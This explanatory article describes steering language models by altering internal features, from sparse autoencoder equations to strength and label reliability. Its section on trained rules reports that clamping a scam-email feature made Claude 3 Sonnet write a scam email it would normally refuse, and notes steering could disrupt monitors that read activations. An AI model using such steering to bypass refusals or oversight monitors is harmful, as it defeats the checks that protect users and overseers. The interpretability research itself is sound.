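# Steering language models by switching internal features on or off, and whether this can make them break their own rules

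## What are features, and what are a model's rules?

Feature steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while it runs. Researchers find a pattern in those numbers that stands for a concept, such as a place or an emotion, and raise or lower its strength as the model produces text. The technique grew out of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. It matters for AI safety because some of these patterns concern fraud or deception, and because steering can change how a model responds to requests it was trained to refuse.

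The best-known case dates from May 2024, when *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported millions of such patterns, which it calls features, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that the AI company Anthropic then offered to the public. One feature became active on the English name of the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had used only text to find the feature. They then clamped the feature, meaning they held it at a chosen value, here ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the ordinary model replied that it had none because it was an AI. The clamped model replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", according to Anthropic's announcement of the research.

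Anthropic put the altered model online for 24 hours. *Golden Gate Claude*, the company's page introducing the demonstration, gives some typical answers. The model advised spending ten dollars on the bridge toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that could not wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) reported asking for names for a pet pelican and getting "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion. These conversations contained no instructions about bridges, and the researchers had not retrained the model.

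### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with thousands of entries in a large model, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Part of what a layer adds comes from earlier tokens, so the vector for "it" can pick up information about a bridge named in the previous sentence. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process with the longer text.

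Steering changes a model's activations, which are the numbers its layers produce for each token of a text. The weights determine how each layer computes these numbers. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Templeton and colleagues studied the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. They expected to find abstract concepts there, after the model has processed the wording of the input and before it determines the wording of the output. The residual stream was also practical to study because it is the sum of all earlier layers' outputs, so a concept built up across several layers should be readable in one place.

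### Concepts as directions

Looking for a concept in a single neuron, one of the many numbers that a layer computes, mostly fails. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) noted in *Toy Models of Superposition* that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things, and that in large language models it seems rare for a neuron to match one clean concept.

The alternative is to look for directions. A list of numbers can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and the concept's strength is how far the point lies along that direction. The activations are then the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where W₁ is the direction of feature 1, x₁ is its strength, and so on. Turning up a concept means adding more of its direction.

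The idea that concepts are stored as directions goes back to vectors for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if the space had a direction for gender. Elhage and colleagues argued that storing information this way suits how networks compute. Most of a network's computation consists of multiplying and adding, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a concept stored as a direction in a single step. A concept stored in a more complex form would take several layers to recover.

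The evidence is broad but uneven. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, truthfulness and many other concepts. It also notes that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of king-and-queen-type analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. Results also depend heavily on which concept researchers test for. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers trained a model on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the board from its activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier that measures position along one direction. Probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

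Researchers therefore separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. Several models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for models of the current type, but accepts that directions approximate many concepts well over a useful range. Steering needs only the weak version, as long as the concept being steered is a direction in the model being steered, so success with a bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet is little evidence about honesty in another model.

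### More concepts than dimensions

A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but a language model handles more concepts than that. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the network uses directions that are almost at right angles. The number of these directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, they cause interference, which means that when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too.

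*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two features, where each f is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. h is positive when only the first feature is present and negative when only the second is. When both are present they cancel to zero, the same value as when neither is present. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, both occur together in one text in ten thousand.

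A network can store more features than it has dimensions when each feature is rarely active. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training small networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how far such results carry over to real networks.

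*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that a layer can store m features, with at most k active at once, in on the order of k² log m dimensions and still let a linear probe read each one. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the layer. The proof does not show how much of this capacity a model uses after training.

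In their framework, the reading of one feature is the sum, over all active features, of each one's strength times its overlap with the probe. The interference a feature causes therefore grows in proportion to its strength. If steering holds a feature at ten times its usual maximum, that feature adds ten times as much interference to the readings of neighbouring features as it ever would in ordinary text.

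### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

Under superposition, the directions do not line up with neurons, and nobody knows in advance which concepts a model has, so researchers have to search for the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network built to find them.

Researchers run the language model on a large body of text and record its activations. The first half of the autoencoder turns each recorded vector into a far longer list of scores, one per candidate feature, and sets negative scores to zero. The second half has a direction for each candidate. It multiplies each direction by its score and adds the results to approximate the original vector. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and the total of the scores. The second penalty pushes most scores to zero, so the autoencoder represents each vector with a handful of features from a very large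 set, called a dictionary. After training, researchers label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses an analogy to explain why a demand for short descriptions could yield concepts that people recognise. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save a little effort by coining one word for both, "sidewalktree". But describing a tree on its own would then need a second word to cancel the sidewalk. Once the situations are varied enough, separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" make descriptions shorter overall.

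Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt vectors explained at least 65% of the variance in the original ones. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. This leaves roughly 12 million live features in the largest dictionary. Most of the features sampled from the smallest dictionary did not closely match any single neuron. For 82% of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

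These dictionaries are far from complete. The reconstruction misses up to about a third of the variance. Sonnet could list every London borough on request, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They estimated that capturing a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features, and that finding every feature with their method would take more computing power than training Sonnet had.

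The size of a dictionary also doesn't show how many concepts a model has, as Shi and colleagues stress, because researchers choose the size before training. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,000 entries. That is more stability than one would expect if features were artefacts of the tool, as the "San Francisco" example might suggest. They worked with embedding models, which turn text into vectors for uses such as search, so the figure does not transfer directly to a chatbot like Sonnet.

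### Trained rules and other rules

Sonnet was a finished product when the researchers steered it, so it had already been trained to refuse certain requests. A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. After this stage it will continue almost any kind of document, including a scam email. The developer then trains it further to behave as an assistant and to turn down certain requests. In refusal training, the developer adjusts the weights to make the model likely to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's version of this training includes Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides the feedback that the model learns from.

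A trained rule is a behaviour that training has instilled in the model. It is a tendency spread through the weights, not an entry in a list that the model looks up, and the abilities it suppresses are still there. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that steering added no capabilities to Sonnet in its experiments, and that jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) try to exploit the model's latent ability to produce harmful text.

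People also use "the model's rules" to mean three things outside the weights. A system prompt is text that a developer or business puts before the conversation, such as an instruction to discuss only cooking. An external filter is separate software, often another model, that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. A usage policy is a published document that sets out what customers may do with the product.

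Steering acts directly on trained rules, because the model computes every trained refusal through the activations that steering changes. Templeton and colleagues found some evidence of this in Sonnet's reply to a question about making an illegal drug. The feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" was a general one for harmful content, active on texts about drugs, violence and abuse. They also got Sonnet to write a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do, by clamping a feature for such emails.

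Steering affects a system prompt less directly. The prompt's wording stays in place, but it can influence the answer only through the activations, where steering competes with it. In the bridge demonstration, steering competed with users' requests in the same way, and people who asked about something else got answers about the bridge. Steering doesn't change an external filter that reads only text, so the filter could still block a scam email from a steered model, but steering might disrupt a monitor that reads the model's own activations. A usage policy applies to people, so altering activations doesn't change it. The "own rules" that steering makes a model break are therefore the trained ones.

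Prompting and fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour, but by different means. A prompt changes the input, which the model processes with the same weights as any other text and may fail to follow. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model on more examples, and the effect lasts across conversations until someone retrains the model or restores the old weights. Steering changes the activations partway through the computation and leaves the input and weights alone, so the original behaviour returns as soon as the intervention stops. Anthropic drew the same contrast when it released the bridge demonstration, and called steering a "precise, surgical change". The change was precise in that it targeted one feature out of millions, but its effects were less so, since the bridge turned up in answers to most questions, relevant or not.

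## How is a feature switched on or off?

Steering a feature requires a way to measure how active it is and a way to change it without changing the rest of the activation. A sparse autoencoder provides both. Its first half, the encoder, measures how active each feature is, and its second half, the decoder, contains each feature's direction in the residual stream.

### The equations of a sparse autoencoder

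Let x be the activation for one token, a list of D numbers. For each feature i, the encoder computes a score:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + aᵢ)

The encoder vector wᵢ also has D entries. The dot product wᵢ · x multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results, so it is large when x points in roughly the same direction as wᵢ. The bias aᵢ is a number that shifts the score up or down. If the bias is negative, a weak match isn't enough to activate the feature. The function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

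The decoder rebuilds the activation from the scores:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, F is the number of features in the dictionary, and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. The decoder starts from the vector b, which is the same for every token, and adds features to it.

Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

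L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)‖d₂‖ + … + f_F(x)‖d_F‖)

The bars stand for the length of a vector, so the first part is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second part is a penalty for every active feature, and λ sets its strength. Templeton and colleagues used λ = 5, after rescaling the activations so that their average squared length was D. They included the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty by halving every score and doubling the length of every direction vector, which would leave x̂ unchanged. The formulas below assume that each dᵢ has length 1.

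A feature therefore has two vectors, wᵢ for detecting it and dᵢ for writing it, which may differ. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, point out that a vector trained to detect something may also reflect other signals that help with detection. They treat the decoder vector, dᵢ, as the better representation of the feature, and it is the one researchers use for steering.

The penalty on active features grows with the size of each score, so training pushes the scores below their proper values, a side effect called shrinkage. Several of the experiments below use Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Its encoders set a score to zero unless it passes a learned threshold, and their loss penalizes the number of active features instead of the sum of their scores.

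### One intervention from start to finish

The methods appendix of *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes how Templeton and colleagues clamped features in Claude 3 Sonnet. For each token, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model processes the text up to the middle layer, and the steering code reads the activation x from the residual stream.
2. The encoder computes every feature's score, including the score fᵢ(x) of the feature to be steered, and the decoder produces the reconstruction x̂.
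3. The code subtracts the reconstruction from the original. The remainder, r = x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to capture.
4. The code replaces fᵢ(x) with a chosen value c, leaves all other scores alone, and runs the decoder again.
5. It adds the remainder r back to the new reconstruction and hands the result to the next layer. The model then continues as usual.

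The researchers applied this to every input and at every token position.

The remainder matters because the dictionaries for Sonnet are incomplete. If the code passed on only the reconstruction, a change in Sonnet's answers might come from the missing information instead of the clamped feature. When the code adds the remainder back, setting c to the feature's existing value changes nothing.

Writing out the steps also shows that they amount to something simple. The new activation is the old one minus the old reconstruction plus the new reconstruction. The two reconstructions differ only in feature i, so everything else cancels:

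x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x))dᵢ

Clamping thus means moving the activation along one direction, by however much the feature falls short of its target or exceeds it.

One feature in Sonnet, an addition feature, was active on code that defined or used functions for adding numbers. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a short program that multiplied 1 by 2 and asked for its output. The ordinary model answered 2. When they clamped the addition feature to five times its maximum, Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs, although the prompt still contained the multiplication sign.

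Researchers can also clamp a feature to a negative value, which the encoder never produces. This adds the feature's direction in reverse. The researchers clamped a feature for errors in code to both positive and negative values. At three times the feature's maximum, Sonnet made up an error message for a program that worked. At minus five times the maximum, it ignored a misspelled variable name and gave the output the program would have produced without the mistake.

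### Clamping, adding and ablating

Clamping is one of three common operations, and a toy example with three numbers per activation shows how they differ. Let the activation be x = (2, 1, 0) and the feature's direction be d = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The simplest way to measure the feature's strength is to project x onto d by taking their dot product: 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

| Operation | Formula | New activation | New reading |
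|---|---|---|---|
| None | x | (2, 1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Clamping to c = 5 | x + (c − x · d)d | (2, 3.64, 3.52) | 5 |
| Adding at strength α = 5 | x + αd | (2, 4, 4) | 5.6 |
| Ablation | x − (x · d)d | (2, 0.64, −0.48) | 0 |

To clamp the feature to 5, the code raises it by 4.4 from its current value of 0.6. It adds 4.4 × 0.6 = 2.64 to the second number and 4.4 × 0.8 = 3.52 to the third. Ablation lowers the feature from 0.6 to zero by subtracting 0.36 from the second number and 0.48 from the third. The first number stays at 2 in both cases because the direction's first number is zero.

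Additive steering shifts the feature by the same amount at every token, whatever its current value, while clamping sets it to the same value at every token. If the feature is at 4 at another token, adding at strength 5 raises it to 9, while clamping raises it to 5. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares adding a fixed vector with methods that move the projection to a target value. In tests on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B model, the fixed vector made the text less coherent at high strengths, while the targeted methods shifted the activations in a more controlled way.

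The toy example also shows interference, where changing one feature unintentionally changes another because their directions overlap. Suppose a second feature has the direction (0, 1, 0) and a value of 1 before the intervention. Clamping the first feature to 5 raises the second to 3.64, and ablating the first lowers the second to 0.64.

A real autoencoder computes a feature's score with its encoder, as in step 2 above, rather than by projecting onto the direction. Suppose the encoder vector in the example is (0, 0.5, 0.7) and the bias is −0.2. The score is then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 instead of 0.6, so clamping to 5 adds 4.7 times the direction, which gives (2, 3.82, 3.76). The difference is small here, but it matters more for ablation. Researchers ablate an autoencoder feature by clamping it to zero, which changes nothing at tokens where the encoder already gives zero. Ablation by projection removes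 everything along the direction, including small and negative amounts.

The same subtraction works on a steering vector. If v is a steering vector and u is a vector of length 1 in another direction, then v − (v · u)u is v with its component along u removed. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of ablation to separate a vector's intended effect from its effect on refusals.

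### Finding a direction

All three operations need a direction. The main ways to get one are to take it from an autoencoder, compute it from contrasting examples, or use a single neuron.

To steer with an autoencoder feature, researchers need an autoencoder trained for the right model and layer, and must then search through thousands or millions of labelled features. They don't have to name the concept in advance, so the search can turn up directions they would not have thought to look for. However, the autoencoder may have no feature for the concept, or the feature's label may be wrong. Steering with a feature can also produce something different from what activates it. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma-2-2B that was active on the names of months but made the model write the digits of years when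 used for steering. On closer inspection, the feature was active only on months that followed a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next.

In the contrastive method, researchers choose a behaviour, collect activations on examples that show it and on examples that don't, average each group, and subtract one average from the other to get a vector. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), this approach grew out of Activation Addition, which used a single pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". A single pair makes a noisy vector because the two prompts differ in more ways than the intended one.

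Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced the noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end. One question, for example, told the model that its developers would like it to use more slang, and asked whether it consented. The letter for "yes" completed one version of the prompt and the letter for "no" the other. The steering vector v is the average difference:

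v = (1/N) × the sum over all N pairs of [h(p, c₊) − h(p, c₋)]

Here p is the question, c₊ is the answer that shows the behaviour, c₋ is the opposite answer, and h is the activation at the answer letter in the chosen layer. The rest of the prompt is identical, so most of the information unrelated to the behaviour cancels out. Generating a vector took less than five minutes on a single graphics processor.

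The researchers tested seven behaviours in two versions of Llama 2 Chat, a model from Meta, with 50 held-out questions for each. In the larger version, the average probability of the answer that accepted changes or correction was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 after adding the vector and 0.45 after subtracting it. But adding the vector for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say, slightly lowered the probability of sycophantic answers, from 0.63 to 0.60.

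The main danger is that the vector captures everything that differs between the groups. In the toy example, suppose the examples with the concept average (2, 1.6, 0.8) and those without it average (2, 1, 0). The difference is the intended direction, (0, 0.6, 0.8). If the first group is also more formal, and formality raises its first number to 3, the difference becomes (1, 0.6, 0.8), and steering with it will make the text more formal too. Answer letters pose the same problem. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations separated by letter for every behaviour, so a dataset in which "A" was always the positive answer would partly produce a vector for the letter A. They checked plots of the activations to see whether these also separated by behaviour.

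Researchers don't need an autoencoder or a set of examples to find a single neuron's direction, because it is one axis of the layer, such as (0, 1, 0) in the toy example. They still have to find out what the neuron responds to, and since many neurons respond to several unrelated things, raising a neuron's activation can strengthen all of those things at once. Whether autoencoder features are a better unit than neurons is part of the wider question of how far to trust the features' labels.

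In direct comparisons, autoencoder features have sometimes worked better than contrastive vectors and sometimes worse. Templeton and colleagues took seven concepts for which feature steering had worked and built a contrastive vector for each from a few short examples. The vectors worked about as well as the features for two of the concepts. For the other five, including secrecy and errors in code, only the features gave useful results. Choosing these concepts and using so few examples both favoured the features, and the researchers noted that contrastive vectors might do as well or better with more examples.

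Larger tests support this. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, with 72 positive and 72 negative training examples per concept. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero. Contrastive vectors averaged 0.239 and autoencoder features 0.165, both low scores. Wu and colleagues attributed the features' result at least partly to poor labels. Jørgensen and Hansen later matched features to concepts using human-labelled forum posts. On some topics, their features scored about as well on the same benchmark as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters.

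Chalnev and colleagues proposed combining the methods' strengths by choosing a steering vector based on its measured effects. They steered Gemma-2-2B with each of 50,000 vectors, had it write short texts, and ran the texts through an autoencoder to see which features had become more active. They fitted a linear formula to these results to predict the effects of any vector, then used it to construct vectors that raise one target feature and disturb the others as little as possible.

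The tests covered nine topics and gave each method a score from 0 to 1, calculated by multiplying success at the task by coherence. These constructed vectors averaged 0.36 at their best strength, compared with 0.22 for contrastive vectors and 0.13 for plain autoencoder features. Results varied widely between topics. Plain features beat contrastive vectors on weddings, while on London both almost completely failed and the constructed vector scored 0.54. The tests used a small model that had not been trained as an assistant, so they provide little evidence about behaviours such as honesty.

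### Which layer

Researchers usually steer near the middle of the network, where they expect to find abstract concepts and where enough layers remain for the change to affect the answer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives similar reasons for choosing layer 40 of the model it studied. A probe could read the behaviour about equally well from a range of layers around layer 40, and half the network came after it and could act on the change.

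Researchers often test every layer and keep the one with the largest effect. Panickssery and colleagues found that steering worked best at layer 13 and its neighbours in the smaller Llama 2 model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. The best layers were similar for all seven behaviours. In plots of the activations, the two kinds of answer separated about a third of the way through the network, often quite suddenly from one layer to the next.

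The layer also affects how precisely the other settings must be chosen. Wu and colleagues found that contrastive vectors scored higher on average at the earlier layer in each model, with 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. As steering got stronger, the amount of the concept in the text rose and then fell at the earlier layers, but kept rising at the later ones.

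Researchers can also steer several layers at once. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) works with 32-layer models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and adds a separate vector with its own strength at each layer in a chosen subset. This gives more control but requires tuning many more settings, and a change at one layer alters the activations that the next steered layer receives.

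### Which tokens

Steering can cover every token or only some of them. Templeton and colleagues steered the user's words as well as the model's answer, so this could change how Sonnet processed the question. Panickssery and colleagues steered only the tokens after the user's prompt. The multi-layer method above steers only the last token at each step as the model writes.

Later tokens draw on earlier ones, so a change at one token can affect many others, and steering at every token may be unnecessary. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes schedules that vary the steering strength with position t, where t = 0 is the last input token and the model's answer starts at t = 1. Prefix steering uses a constant strength for the first k positions and zero afterwards, so k = 1 steers only the last input token. Another schedule reduces the strength exponentially, as c₀e^(−t/τ), where c₀ is the starting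 strength and a larger τ makes the reduction slower.

Other methods adjust the steering strength to the text. *One Token Can Be Enough* describes one that computes the next token's probabilities with and without a strong trial push, and steers only weakly where the push would barely change them. Another uses a probe for the desired property and steers harder where the probe's score is low. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) argues for varying the strength by token because an instruction in the prompt also changes each later token's activations by a different amount. It proposes a method that learns to imitate those amounts.

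### How strong, and why too much produces nonsense

Reported strengths are hard to compare because each group uses its own units. Templeton and colleagues state a clamped value as a multiple of the feature's highest value in the autoencoder's training data. In additive steering, the same multiplier has a bigger effect if the vector is longer. When Chalnev and colleagues collected their 50,000 vectors, they avoided this problem by setting each vector's strength so that the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 0.5.

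For Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues typically used values between −10 and 10. They usually had to go beyond a feature's normal range to get interesting results, and suspected this was because they changed only one feature at a time. In ordinary text, a feature is often active alongside several related ones, so a single feature may have to make up for the others. At around 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated endlessly.

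*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains mathematically what happens at such extremes. Language models repeatedly normalise their activations, rescaling each one to a standard size before using it. This keeps the proportions between the numbers in an activation but discards their overall magnitude. If the steering vector is far larger than everything else in the activation, the normalised result consists almost entirely of the steering vector.

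The toy example shows this if normalisation divides an activation by its length. The original activation (2, 1, 0) becomes about (0.89, 0.45, 0), and the first number, which has nothing to do with the steered feature, is the largest. Adding the direction at strength 5 gives (2, 4, 4), which becomes (0.33, 0.67, 0.67). The first number is smaller but still carries information. At strength 500 the activation is (2, 301, 400), which becomes roughly (0.004, 0.60, 0.80). This is almost exactly the steering direction, and the result would be nearly the same for any other prompt.

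Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in a standard language model when the steering covers every position. As the strength grows, the probabilities of the next token approach fixed values that depend on the steering vector rather than the prompt. The words that the model has just written lose their influence too, which would explain why it repeats itself. When steering towards joy at a strength of 200, the most probable next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

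They also analysed moderate strengths, using a simplified model where each concept is a set of tokens and each context contains only one concept. As steering gets stronger, most tokens related to the target concept first become more probable and then less so, while a few keep gaining until they leave little probability for the rest. Unrelated tokens start to decline earlier than related ones. Over a range of intermediate strengths, the concept is prominent and the model still has a varied choice of words. The best strength depends on the context, so one setting will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. They observed the same rise and fall in real models of many sizes.

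In this analysis, if a model's predictions are already as good as its training data allow, steering them in any direction makes them worse on average. For small strengths, the loss rises with the square of the strength, so very weak steering does almost no damage, but doubling the strength makes the damage about four times as large. In tests on a million tokens of web text, the loss rose in this way near zero and levelled off at high strengths, where the prompt no longer mattered.

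The same trade-off appears when researchers evaluate the text itself. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made answers less relevant to the user's instruction with every method they tested. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence fell to 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 under prompting, and the steered text was more often repetitive or disconnected. Excessive strength can also narrow the model's topics rather than produce random words. When Chalnev and colleagues pushed their London vector far above its best strength, the model wrote only about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London.

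Standard tests can miss such damage. Panickssery and colleagues found little change in Llama 2's results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, but larger multipliers made its free-form answers visibly worse. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that declines in knowledge or fluency scores did not predict when text would become incoherent. In its experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, pushing the model towards an extreme personality trait made its text incoherent at lower strengths, and more abruptly, than suppressing the trait did.

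Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing a strength in two stages. Researchers first find the strength at which the output clearly breaks down, for example because it no longer depends on the prompt, and rule out anything stronger. They then pick the remaining strength that brings out the concept most without raising the loss above a preset limit. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned each feature separately because features need different strengths. They tried values from 100 to 575 in steps of 25 and tested the chosen value on instructions they had not used to select it.

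## Does a feature do what its label says?

Choosing a good layer and strength helps only if the feature is the right one, and researchers usually choose features by their labels. A dictionary with millions of features is too large to label by hand, so a second language model reads the texts that activate each feature most and writes a short description. To score a description, researchers test how well a model can use it to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. The description and its score are based only on when the feature is active, so they don't show how it changes the model's answer, which is what matters for steering.

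### Two tests of a label

Templeton and colleagues looked for two kinds of evidence that a feature matches its label. The first is specificity, which means the concept is reliably present in the text whenever the feature is active. The second is influence on behaviour, which means changing the feature changes the model's output in a way that fits the concept.

To measure specificity, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features from 0 (the feature had nothing to do with the text) to 3 (it cleanly identified the text). Strong activations matched the labels well and weak ones less so. For instance, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had more trouble measuring whether a feature is active every time its concept appears, because it is hard to collect an unbiased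 sample of texts about a concept.

Researchers labeled the code-error feature by elimination. The feature was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a Python program and on the same misspelling in two other programming languages, so it wasn't specific to Python. It was inactive on "turn rihgt" in a set of walking directions, which ruled out a general typo feature. Division by zero and invalid inputs also activated it, so it covered more than misspellings.

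The steering results fit this label. Raising the feature made Sonnet invent an error message, and clamping it to a negative value made Sonnet ignore a real bug. When the researchers also added a prompt for a new line of code at the end of the input, the negatively clamped model rewrote the program without the bug, though this depended on the exact wording of the input.

The addition feature passed both tests too. It was active on the function name "bar" when the program defined bar as adding two numbers, and inactive when bar multiplied them. It was also active when bar only called another function that added, so the feature responded to what the function did rather than to a plus sign. Clamping it, as in the earlier example, made Sonnet treat a multiplication as an addition.

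These results are good evidence because the labels came from texts that activated the features, yet they also predicted the effects of steering in many experiments on texts that did not. But Templeton and colleagues chose the four features in the specificity test because they were easy to interpret, and did not present them as typical. Their checks on randomly chosen features tested only what activates a feature, so they don't show how often a label also predicts the effect of steering.

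### Similar features with different effects

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results published in May, describes features that pass the first test and fail the second. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate what a model's layers compute instead of rebuilding their activations. The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass in one word. Two features were active on the same token of the question. Both were most active on code about the colour green, and both directly raised the probability of words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

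The researchers attributed the difference to each feature's connections. A feature affects the answer through later features it strengthens or weakens. They ranked these connections by weight, adjusted for how often the two features are active together in ordinary text. The feature that had no effect fed into later features for hex codes, the six-character codes that programmers use for colours. The effective one fed into features for naming colours in several languages, including one for producing the word "green".

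The researchers tested this explanation by asking for the hex value of green. Suppressing the hex feature now changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). Both features were about green, but the label was too coarse to show which questions each one would affect.

To see whether connections help more generally, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given question when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one, and varied the information it received. The score is (r − 1)/(n − 1), where r is the rank of the correct feature and n is the number of features in the group. Ranking the correct feature first scores 0, and a random order averages 0.5.

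| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Given only the texts from which labels are usually written, Opus did little better than chance. Its score of 0.457 corresponds to an average rank of about 2.8 in a group of five, compared with 3 for guessing, and the best score corresponds to about 2.4. Each group was deliberately made up of similar features, so the result means that labels are a poor guide to choosing among features with nearly the same label, which are common in a large dictionary. Labels may still help to distinguish unrelated features, such as those for green and joy.

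The distinctions between features can be fine. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, the researchers examined three features that all seemed to be about blue. They judged one to be about colours in general and another about red, green and blue as a set. Only suppressing the third, which concerned naming the colour blue, changed the answer. Anthropic asked readers to treat these results like remarks at a lab meeting, and ten groups is a small sample. The researchers also used the method to find which of several features related to desperation changed a model's conduct in a test.

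### A replication on Llama 3.1

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) therefore tried to reproduce the Sonnet results on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They used public autoencoders with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Their steering strengths are not multiples of a feature's maximum, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's.

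The basic results held up. A layer-18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and it was more active the closer a text was to the topic. When asked to continue "My favorite drink is", the ordinary model wrote about a margarita, while the model steered with this feature wrote about coffee. Lowering the feature removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast. Steering also worked with more abstract features, including one for regret and mourning and one for phrases such as "would have". It worked best in the middle layers, tended to produce chaotic output in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

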